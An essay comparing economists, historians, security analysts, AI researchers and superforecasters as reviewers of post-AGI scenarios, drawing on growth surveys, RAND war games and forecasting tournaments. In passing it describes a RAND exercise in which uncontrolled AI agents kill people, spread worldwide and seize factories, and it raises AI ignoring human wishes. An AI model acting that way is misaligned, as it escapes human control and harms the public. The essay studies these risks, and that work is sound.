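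This reviewer questioned how long such growth would last. Bill Gates's fortune grew by roughly $4 billion in a year, so the reviewer used that as a ceiling on what one person could consume annually. Average income per person would reach the ceiling in about 46 years at 30% growth, and in more than 600 years at 2%. Once everyone has as much as a person can use, output per person might stop rising, even if people still want new things. The ceiling is crude, because a rise in the value of someone's shares isn't consumption. But it addresses whether people would want the extra output, which Jones's review doesn't discuss.

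Davidson credited a third economist, Anton Korinek, with drawing attention to what GDP includes. If statisticians count only what people consume, growth may stop when people have had enough. If they also count what AI systems and robots consume, growth could continue for much longer. A reviewer who calls a scenario's growth figure impossible may therefore be using a different definition of GDP from the scenario's author.

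Jones and the seven-hour reviewer knew the same growth theory but disagreed about whether 30% growth was a serious possibility. Both of them, and Davidson, found a short burst more believable than a long one. On this evidence, economists are more reliable at judging which of two scenarios is less believable than at judging how likely either one is.

### Forecasts for 2100 and 2300

Economists have been more willing to give numbers when climate policy required them. A ton of carbon dioxide emitted today does damage for centuries, and the cost of that damage depends on future incomes. Christensen's 2013 slides, *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth*, list only one earlier survey of economists' uncertainty about long-run growth, an unpublished one that its author had sent to seven experts.

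The survey that grew out of those slides asked economists for low, middle and high growth estimates for six groups of countries, and its organisers compared the answers with a statistical projection from past data. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) reported median growth of 2.1% a year in world income per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They concluded that studies of climate change assumed much too little uncertainty.

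That distribution is of average growth over 90 years, so a short period of 30% growth can fit within it. Ten years at 30% and eighty at 2.1% average about 4.9%, which is two and a half standard deviations above the median. The economists would have found such a century very surprising, but their forecasts don't exclude it.

*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with ten economists by Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. The interviews took place in 2019 and 2020 and lasted about two hours each. Each economist gave five points on a probability distribution for income per person in the rich countries of the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The panel included Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones, all of whom have written about technology and growth.

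The institute also tested the economists. Nine of the ten answered eleven questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already knew, giving a range as well as a best guess. Rennert and colleagues then gave weight only to those whose ranges contained the right answer about as often as they should, and six of the nine passed. That is a good result, because about three quarters of the experts in a review of 49 similar studies failed. But the questions were about the existing world economy, so the test shows only that these economists know the limits of their knowledge of that economy.

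Most of the panel expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. The reason they gave most often for why growth might be high was rapid technological progress, and for why it might be low, climate change. The combined panel put a 98% chance on average growth between −0.6% and 4.4% a year through 2300. Growth of 4.4% a year for 280 years would make people about 170,000 times richer. Forty-six years of 30% growth followed by no growth would give the same total, so readers can't tell from the long-run average alone whether a panel thinks explosive growth is possible.

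The organisers left out the answers of one expert who allowed for events that would end civilisation, explaining that such events were outside the survey's scope and would have distorted the combined result. They also capped the most extreme paths in the statistical model, partly because no country on record has averaged more than 3% growth for a hundred years. Both choices are defensible for setting a price on carbon, but a panel on post-AGI scenarios can't copy them, because the outcomes they removed are a large part of what it has to judge.

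### Economists and AI specialists on the same questions

Economists and AI specialists answered the same questions in the newest large survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026, the participants were 69 academic economists, 52 AI experts (including employees of AI companies and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters (highly accurate forecasters) and 401 members of the public.

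The economists expected about as much progress in AI as the AI experts did. They put the chance of at least moderate progress by 2030 at 61%, against 62% for the AI experts. Moderate progress would include AI that completes five-day coding tasks and runs laboratories with some supervision. The median respondent in each group also expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat faster than official forecasts.

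Everyone surveyed also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario of much faster progress, in which AI in 2030 outperforms all people at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all industrial and household work. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Under it, their median forecast was for growth of only about 3.5% a year, a rate the United States last sustained over a decade in the 1990s. They expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from about 62% now, and the richest tenth to own 80% of the country's wealth.

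Economists who expected little change pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power stations. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Jones had raised a similar objection in 2021, that 30% growth was far outside any historical precedent. Some of the respondents who forecast the highest growth expected a burst of scientific discovery. Others doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, or even that the United States would still exist.

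The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% range for growth ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Since the dispute is about economics, it is a reason to put economists on a panel, but the verdict may vary a lot depending on which economist the organiser picks.

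### When the old numbers stop applying

Economists also worry about transfer. In the 1960s many of them believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions for decades. When governments relied on this, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and the pattern broke down. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued more generally that a relationship estimated from past data reflects how people behaved under the policies of the time, and that they behave differently when the policies change.

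Lucas's remedy was to build models from features that policy changes don't affect, chiefly people's preferences and the available technology. This works for a new tax or a new central banker. But AGI changes the technology by definition, and it may add a large population of agents whose preferences nobody has measured.

The critique weakens some economic arguments more than others. Hanson's argument about wages uses no estimates. He reasons that free copying drives the wage towards the cost of hardware, whatever that cost is. The bottleneck calculation is much more vulnerable because it relies on ρ, a parameter that describes how people replaced one good or service with another in an economy where people did the work. The table shows how much the result changes with ρ. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made a related complaint. He thought the economists were treating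 AI as something that makes existing workplaces more productive, whereas fleets of robots would do away with the building layouts, shifts and layers of management that exist only because the workers are human.

So an economist's judgment is most likely to be right when it is least precise. She can say with some confidence that a scenario is wrong about whether the wages of easily copied workers will rise or fall. If she says that growth can't exceed 7%, she is relying on numbers from the economy before AGI.

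### Property, law and who is in charge

Hanson's most persistent critic on this point was the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, who had read a draft of the book about ems. According to Hanson's *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Danaylov objected to a future in which private firms make the law, some ems run 1,000 times faster than others and have 1,000 times the votes, and an em that can't pay for its storage may be deleted. He compared such deletion to shooting tenants who fall behind on the rent. He said no social science could justify such things and called the draft extremist politics in disguise.

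Hanson replied that he was predicting these outcomes, not recommending them. He took Danaylov to be claiming that nobody can predict anything that depends on ethical choices, and suspected that Danaylov wouldn't have objected to a forecast of greater equality. Hanson is right that a prediction isn't a recommendation. A reviewer who marks a scenario down for being unpleasant confuses the two, as Danaylov did.

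Danaylov's example still shows that supply and demand can explain why an owner would want to delete an unprofitable em, but can't establish that the law would allow it. Creditors could once have debtors imprisoned, and most countries have since ended the practice. The argument that wages would fall has the same weakness, because a government could prevent the fall by requiring licenses for copying or giving every em a right to a minimum income. Hanson could answer that places with such rules would lose out to places without them. That may be true, but it is a claim about rivalry between states, and economists have tested it much less thoroughly than the effect of a bad harvest on the price of bread.

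The calculation based on Bill Gates's fortune assumes that people own the output and that their wants have a limit. The economist who made it also asked why people would stay in charge, and when an AI system that produces most new ideas might start ignoring what people want. Growth theory assumes that people stay in charge and that their wants still count. Historians and security analysts have studied more closely than growth theorists whether owners keep their property when power shifts so suddenly.

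## The case for historians and security analysts

When power shifts suddenly, some owners keep their wealth and others lose it. Britain paid slave owners, who still had allies in Parliament, £20 million when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s. Slave owners in the American South had little left to bargain with after they lost the Civil War, and they got nothing. A historian who reviews a scenario in which the shareholders of AI companies own almost everything in 2050 can ask why everyone else would still honour those shares.

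Historians know how earlier upheavals turned out, while the economists who lived through industrialisation, for example, could not know how it would end. At least one organiser has valued that knowledge and put a historian on an American panel that imagined who might dig into a nuclear waste store thousands of years from now. Security analysts are qualified because they give advice about events that have never happened, and governments act on it.

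### Beliefs about history in arguments over AI

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives another reason to consult people who study the past. It argues that disputes over whether AGI would transform society depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about how technology changes. The paper calls those who expect a profound effect "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and divides each camp into strong and weak by how certain its members are. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he considers the change inevitable, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak one because he considers it likely. Theodore Modis, a weak skeptic, makes long-range forecasts but expects growth to level off. Strong skeptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden distrust such forecasts altogether.

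Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether anything non-biological can be intelligent and how anyone would recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. In their account, progress accelerates if innovations multiply faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up, because each innovation makes the next easier, and stalls if bottlenecks multiply faster. Work they cite suggests that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, which favours the skeptics unless AGI can do the research itself.

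A panel on post-AGI scenarios can skip most of the argument about non-biological intelligence, because AGI already exists in those scenarios. The other two disagreements remain, and data may not settle them soon. Modis thinks technological progress follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but thinks each gives way to a steeper successor, so that progress as a whole is exponential. An S-curve looks much like an exponential curve until it starts to bend.

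Neither kind of curve has a reliable record. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States, internet use is now around 92% and still rising. Henry Adams, himself a historian, extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

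Fisher and Severini conclude that policymakers should widen their idea of expertise to include many more philosophers of history, science and technology, epistemologists and political theorists. They also blame universities for dismissing long-term questions about technology, which means few academics have practised answering them. Their argument shows that technical knowledge isn't enough, but not that a historian's answers would be better. Some of the disagreement is also technical. For example, researchers can test whether AI systems deteriorate when they learn mostly from the output of other AI systems, a worry Fisher and Severini mention.

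### What a historian can check

Historians can compare a scenario with the record on how fast people adopt new technology, who resists it and which institutions survive. Electricity is a well-studied case of slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rebuild the factory around the flow of work. Anyone who writes a scenario in which every factory runs without people two years after AGI arrives has to explain why adoption would be so much faster than it was for electric motors.

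Alain Enthoven, an economist who advised the American defence secretary in the 1960s, gave examples of resistance and survival in the American Heritage interview *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*. Generals who had spent their careers on bombers were delighted by anything that made bombers fly higher or faster, but took no interest in inventions that made bombers obsolete, such as the missile submarine. Enthoven also recalled army forts in South Dakota that hadn't seen action in a hundred years. When the Pentagon tried to close one, the owners of the drugstore and the gas station across the street would write to their senator. A historian would expect similar letters in a scenario where AGI makes whole ministries pointless, and would want to know why the letters failed.

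However, a single striking precedent can dominate a discussion. When swine flu broke out at an American army camp in 1976, officials had the 1918 pandemic in mind, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May discuss this case in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how officials use history. They advise decision-makers to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and then to write down an analogy's similarities and differences before drawing a lesson from it. Here is such a list for the claim that AGI will spread as electricity did.

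| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Almost every industry can use it. | AGI could plan the reorganisation of work, and electricity couldn't. |
| The largest gains come after owners reorganise the work. | Software can spread over existing networks in days, but factories had to buy and install motors. |
| It needs expensive equipment, such as power stations or data centres. | Electricity had no aims of its own, and AGI might. |

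The similarities between electricity and AGI matter most for things that somebody has to build, such as robots and factories, while the differences matter most for office work. So the electricity analogy gives a historian grounds to doubt a scenario in which robots run every factory within two years, but much weaker grounds to doubt one in which software does all the accounting by then. One open question from the list is how much faster construction would go if AGI planned it.

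### When the analogy decides the answer

A historian who compared AI to nuclear weapons might reach a different verdict. The comparison is already popular, and Fisher and Severini quote António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who said in 2023 that AI's own developers had declared it a threat on par with nuclear war. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, and the Soviet Union tested one only four years after the United States did. Someone with this history in mind will readily believe that governments would seize the AI companies, and will doubt that shareholders could end up running the world. Private ownership and slow adoption will seem more natural to someone who compares AI to electricity.

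Listing an analogy's similarities and differences doesn't remove the problem, because the historian who favors the analogy also writes the list. It helps more to have the historian write lists for two analogies that suggest opposite conclusions. Electricity and nuclear weapons both required enormous plants before they had much effect, so both histories count against a scenario in which AGI remakes the physical economy without years of construction. The two histories conflict over who controls the technology, so on that point the historian learns only that the scenario needs to answer the question.

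Both analogies may also be poor. The closest parallel to AGI could be the arrival of human intelligence, which Yudkowsky cited in arguing against Hanson, but nobody kept records of it.

### Advice on a war nobody had fought

Nuclear weapons also provide the best precedent for using security analysts as reviewers. In the 1950s the Air Force paid economists, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND to think about a war between two nuclear powers, which had never happened and which they hoped never would. Enthoven worked at RAND for four years before he went to the Pentagon.

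According to a popular story, a general questioned Enthoven's lack of experience, and Enthoven replied that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. The story may have been embellished over time. It appears neither in the American Heritage interview nor in Time's *Defense*, a profile of Enthoven at 32. Time reports that he and his colleagues tended to regard officers' appeals to experience as "emotion". They had a point, since a general who had bombed Germany had experience of a different kind of war.

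Enthoven's case against a new bomber, the B-70, shows what the civilians offered instead. He argued that nuclear forces were meant to deter an attack by being able to strike back after one. Bombers were kept at a few air bases, where a surprise missile attack could destroy them, so they might even invite an attack. Submarines were safe from such an attack. The Air Force answered that a commander could launch bombers on a warning and call them back if it proved false. Enthoven's side replied that the bombers had to take off on a warning only because they were vulnerable on the ground. Anyone can follow this argument and look for a weak step, even without experience of nuclear war.

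The precedent is weaker than it looks, because no nuclear war has tested the strategists' theories. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's early war games, notes that much of the classic literature on strategy treats the strategists as luminaries who saved the world, while popular culture treats them as men without a moral compass. The absence of a nuclear war could mean that their advice worked or that the world was lucky.

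Some of the civilians' other judgments were tested against evidence. *Military Vs. Civilian*, Enthoven's reply to a colonel who had criticised him, defends the choice of the F-4 fighter over the F-105. Air Force leaders in the 1950s had thought that all wars would be nuclear and had designed the F-105 mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. By Enthoven's account, the F-4 proved better in the wars that were actually fought.

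The strategists also had more facts than a post-AGI panel has. They knew what a hydrogen bomb did, how many bases the Air Force had and who the enemy was. A reviewer of a post-AGI scenario may have to rely on the scenario itself for what the weapon does and who the enemy is.

### War games about AGI

RAND now runs exercises in which people act out a crisis caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one such exercise, which began in the spring of 2025. In the two-hour exercise, participants played senior officials advising the president. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and had to recommend a response without knowing who was behind it. One week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried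 out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Officials filled all 11 places in the fourth run but only one of 12 in the third. In Canada, government officials spent a full day on scenarios with academics and business people in the spring of 2025, according to *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from CIGI, the research institute that held the event with the government's Privy Council Office.

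RAND asked its players to respond to the scenario, not to judge whether it could happen. Their responses still help a reviewer, because they expose steps that a written scenario can skip. For example, a writer might simply state that the government shut down the infected machines. Players in all four runs wanted to do this but doubted that the United States could. They didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, and they would have needed help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. To make the scenario believable, a writer has to explain how the government gained the ability to shut the machines down.

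The players' choices also depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves against Taiwan. If AI agents had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A government could hardly do both at once. So a scenario in which the great powers unite against a rogue AI within days must explain how they learned so quickly that none of them was behind the attack.

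A game has a narrower use than a forecast. RAND chooses the crisis, and the players argue about what to do next. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an exercise involving biological threats, proposes measures such as better disease surveillance and more intelligence gathering, but gives no odds. Repeating a game doesn't produce odds either. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. If all the players in a hundred runs recommended an attack on a data centre, RAND would learn something about officials and analysts, but nothing about how often such a crisis will occur.

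The design of a game can determine how it ends. RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built a Cold War game in the 1950s. The mathematicians' game led to nuclear war several times, while the social scientists' game never did. In one session of the mathematicians' game, the two superpowers exchanged hydrogen bombs early on, and a fictional Middle Eastern power then occupied both of them. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to the realism of the social scientists' game, which made the players feel responsible for what they did. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. The social scientists complained that their rivals had hidden human judgment in the game's variables rather than removing it. The designer of an AGI game makes similar choices when deciding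 the AI system's goals and how fast it spreads.

Some war games look prophetic afterwards. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the Sigma games on Vietnam with players as senior as the president's national security adviser, and the Hoover Institution calls the result a "chillingly accurate forecast" of where the war might lead. Schneider and Ganz (2024) make a similar claim in the title of *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*. Jacquelyn Schneider said in a Hoover Institution interview that when officials played again, the outcome was much the same. That deserves some weight, because two games that agree are less likely to reflect one odd session. But people remember the games that came true, and nobody can work out a success rate without counting the ones that didn't. The players also had a great deal of relevant history to draw on, and Schneider said they often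 reasoned from the Cuban Missile Crisis, only a couple of years earlier.

RAND's AGI exercises are designed to prepare the government for a crisis that might come soon, so they are set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players are told to assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little. This makes the exercises a fair test of a scenario's opening weeks, but little help in judging its account of society twenty years later.

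### How certain security officials are

We might expect a reviewer who has spent a career on uncertain threats to know how uncertain those threats are. Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested this using 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at four defence colleges. Most questions concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, which Friedman scored later.

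When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave a statement a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so a lower score is better. A judgment of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If only 57% of such statements are true, the average score is about 0.35. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence outweighed this knowledge. 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain every time.

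Friedman also asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%, so officials tended to believe whichever version they saw. This matters for scenario review because a panel usually sees one very detailed version of the future and has to say whether it could happen.

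Security analysts may have their own motives for finding a threat believable. Enthoven complained that some people exaggerated the enemy's strength to get more forces. Officials with no such motive could still be inclined to believe in threats if Friedman's result applies to scenarios.

The study measured quick survey answers, though, not finished work. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. He also found that overconfidence was easy to reduce. Officials who spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who hadn't. His results give good reason to distrust a security analyst's first impression of a scenario, but less reason to distrust a judgment the analyst has spent a week on.

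### Rivals that are not states or people

Security analysts know how governments signal, bluff and misread one another, which helps them judge a scenario like the Future of Life Institute's 2045, where the great powers are still rivals. They also have some experience of actors that aren't states, such as terrorist groups, and historians can draw on the example of the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army. Both professions therefore have some precedents for a scenario in which an AI company becomes as powerful as a government.

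But all of these actors were run by people. Enthoven's argument for submarines assumed an enemy who could foresee the retaliation and would want to avoid it, as a Soviet leader with cities to lose would. An AI system with copies on thousands of computers may have nothing comparable to lose, or may value something that no analyst would think of threatening. RAND's players faced this problem in the second half of their exercise. The AI agents' motives were unknown and the agents didn't communicate, and the players said they needed to understand the agents' psychology better before deciding how to talk to them.

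Analysts can still do part of their usual work, because they judge a rival's capabilities as well as its intentions. They can ask how much computing power and electricity the agents need, who could cut these off, and which networks the agents would have to break into. These questions have answers even if the agents want nothing a person would recognise. To predict what the agents would do next, a panel needs someone who knows what makes AI systems behave as they do. AI researchers have at least built and tested the current ones.

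## The case for AI researchers and the case for practised forecasters

AI researchers can tell a panel what current AI systems still get wrong and how quickly those failures have been disappearing. Economists need others to supply this information because their growth calculations depend heavily on the share of tasks that AI can do. Practised forecasters answer that people who know a subject well are often poor at predicting it, and that the only way to tell who predicts well is to score their predictions. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has put the same questions to both groups, and enough time has passed to score some of the answers.

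### Knowing the machines

The researchers' case is strongest when AI is changing fast. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains why in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), although he doesn't side with either group. Superforecasters have been accurate in ordinary times, but if AI is moving so quickly that only people working at the frontier understand the trends, a panel should listen to those people. They know, for example, how performance has risen with computing power, and can say whether the AI in a scenario is a larger version of today's systems or needs a discovery that nobody has made.

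AI researchers have a mixed record of predicting developments in their own field. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that drew 170 replies from 549 invitations. They asked which approaches would contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions, and respondents could choose several. Only 40% chose neural networks, the basis of nearly all of today's leading AI systems, while 48% chose cognitive science.

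The answers also depended on who counted as an expert. Müller and Bostrom asked what such machines would do to humanity in the long run. People who had attended two conferences on AGI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, three times the 8% given by the most cited authors in AI.

### Answers that move with the wording

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has run larger surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 37 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that put the same question to 2,778 researchers. Their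 combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the change may only show that researchers respond to evidence.

A change that comes from the wording is harder to defend. The same researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years after the date they gave for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to slow adoption, but the survey asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and an occupation can be automatable without any employer automating it. It is also hard to name an occupation that machines couldn't take over if they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of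 a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Questions about risk have a similar problem. In 2022 some respondents gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Others gave a median 10% chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and would go extinct or permanently lose power as a result, even though this is only one way for things to go extremely badly. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the difference may be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions and both medians were close to the border between 5% and 10%.

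Few people are still better placed than AI researchers to judge what a machine will be able to do. Those in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. But a scenario also describes what voters, companies and armies do once the machines exist, and training AI systems doesn't give researchers practice in predicting that. About two thirds of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

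### A measured record

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting contest that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, held in the 2010s. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers online, scored their forecasts and each year named the best 2% superforecasters. Some volunteers must have scored well through luck, which rarely lasts, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years. Open Philanthropy relied on this record when it paid for superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report.

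Forecasters consider a record of scored predictions better evidence of good judgment than a professorship. The political experts in Tetlock's earlier study predicted poorly despite their excellent credentials. A good forecaster typically starts with how often similar things have happened, then adjusts for what is unusual about the case. She can do this for a coup or a vaccine without being a specialist in either. On this view, if an AI researcher has never recorded a forecast and checked it later, the panel would have to take her judgment on trust.

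Forecasters earned their scores on questions unlike those about a world after AGI. Karger's examples include who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost and whether a country would see protests. Forecasters usually had the answer within a year or two, and they could start from the long histories of elections and gold prices, but there is no such history for a society run by machines. Most research on forecasting also uses questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not happen, so nobody will learn whether a forecaster who said 1% was worse than one who said one in a million.

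The designers of the institute's tournament knew this. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. They wanted a tournament that would also reward good explanations.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

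The institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It wanted to learn what probability specialists and superforecasters gave to a catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, disease or climate change, and whether either group could persuade the other. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

To find experts, the organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them were experts in one of the subjects. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. Some had ties to effective altruism, and on average they may have been younger than most readers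 would imagine. He also suspects that the most worried specialists were too busy to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Experts worked in teams with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
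3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw another team's forecasts and could revise its own again.

Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants had to explain their forecasts and wrote more than five million words.

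For the short-run questions, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030, using a scoring rule that rewards people for stating what they really believe. A promise of payment in 2100 motivates nobody, so for the long-run questions participants gave their own forecasts without payment. They then predicted what the other experts and the superforecasters would say, and the institute rewarded them for coming close. Teammates also voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

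Karger and his collaborators had some evidence that paying people to predict other people's answers works. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them all short-run questions. People who earned money for matching superforecasters did about as well as people who earned it for being right, and both did better than people with no incentive. This doesn't show that the method works for 2100, because if the superforecasters are wrong about 2100, it pays people to repeat the mistake.

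Rodriguez and Harris give the main results. "Experts" here means specialists in the subject of the question.

| Forecast for 2100 or earlier | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 25% | 2–3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
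| A natural event, such as an asteroid, causes extinction | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The experts and the superforecasters agreed about asteroids, for which there are millions of years of evidence, so the experts were not gloomier about everything. The two groups were also closer on what AI would be able to do than on whether it would cause extinction. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, and both thought that AI would write bestselling books by the middle of the century. They disagreed far more about economic growth. Karger thinks this was because the superforecasters expected the world to adopt the new abilities gradually and under regulation. AI researchers have no special knowledge of how quickly the world would adopt them.

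### Why the gap stayed open

Before any discussion, the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. Four months later the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts still thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger doesn't attribute even this narrowing to argument. More experts than superforecasters had dropped out, and news about AI safety may have reassured some of those who stayed.

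Some exchanges went well, with one person pointing out a fact that another had missed. Others made no progress. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinions, and they would repeat themselves. Some participants complained that others hardly engaged. Karger said parts of the discussion read like an argument between two ten-year-olds, though he also found excellent conversations. He regrets including so many questions and leaving people to argue on a website without anyone to guide them.

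Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. People weigh evidence more carefully when they might soon look foolish. When that risk is distant, as it is with forecasts for 2100, they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits the explanation, but superforecasters also won't look foolish over their 2100 forecasts any time soon.

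People who rated one risk highly also tended to rate the others highly. They may have had a general sense that civilisation is fragile, or they may have expected AI to make war and disease more dangerous. Karger's results don't show which. A general sense of fragility would be a problem for a scenario panel, since two reviewers who disagree about how fragile society is now might for that reason reach opposite verdicts on a post-AGI society.

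The percentages may partly depend on how the institute asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the two groups in the tournament. The institute then showed them the true odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. Their median estimate fell to one in 30 million. When the institute removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the new lowest figure, so they may have meant only that the risk was very small. As of 2024 the institute hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how far their estimates of 3% and 0.38% would move.

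### The first marks

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could mark 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to four results that AI later achieved. Three are scores on standard tests (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

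| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. This is the best evidence that researchers should be among the judges, but it is limited because all four results depend on the same advances in language models. The superforecasters may have made a single mistake that affected all four forecasts.

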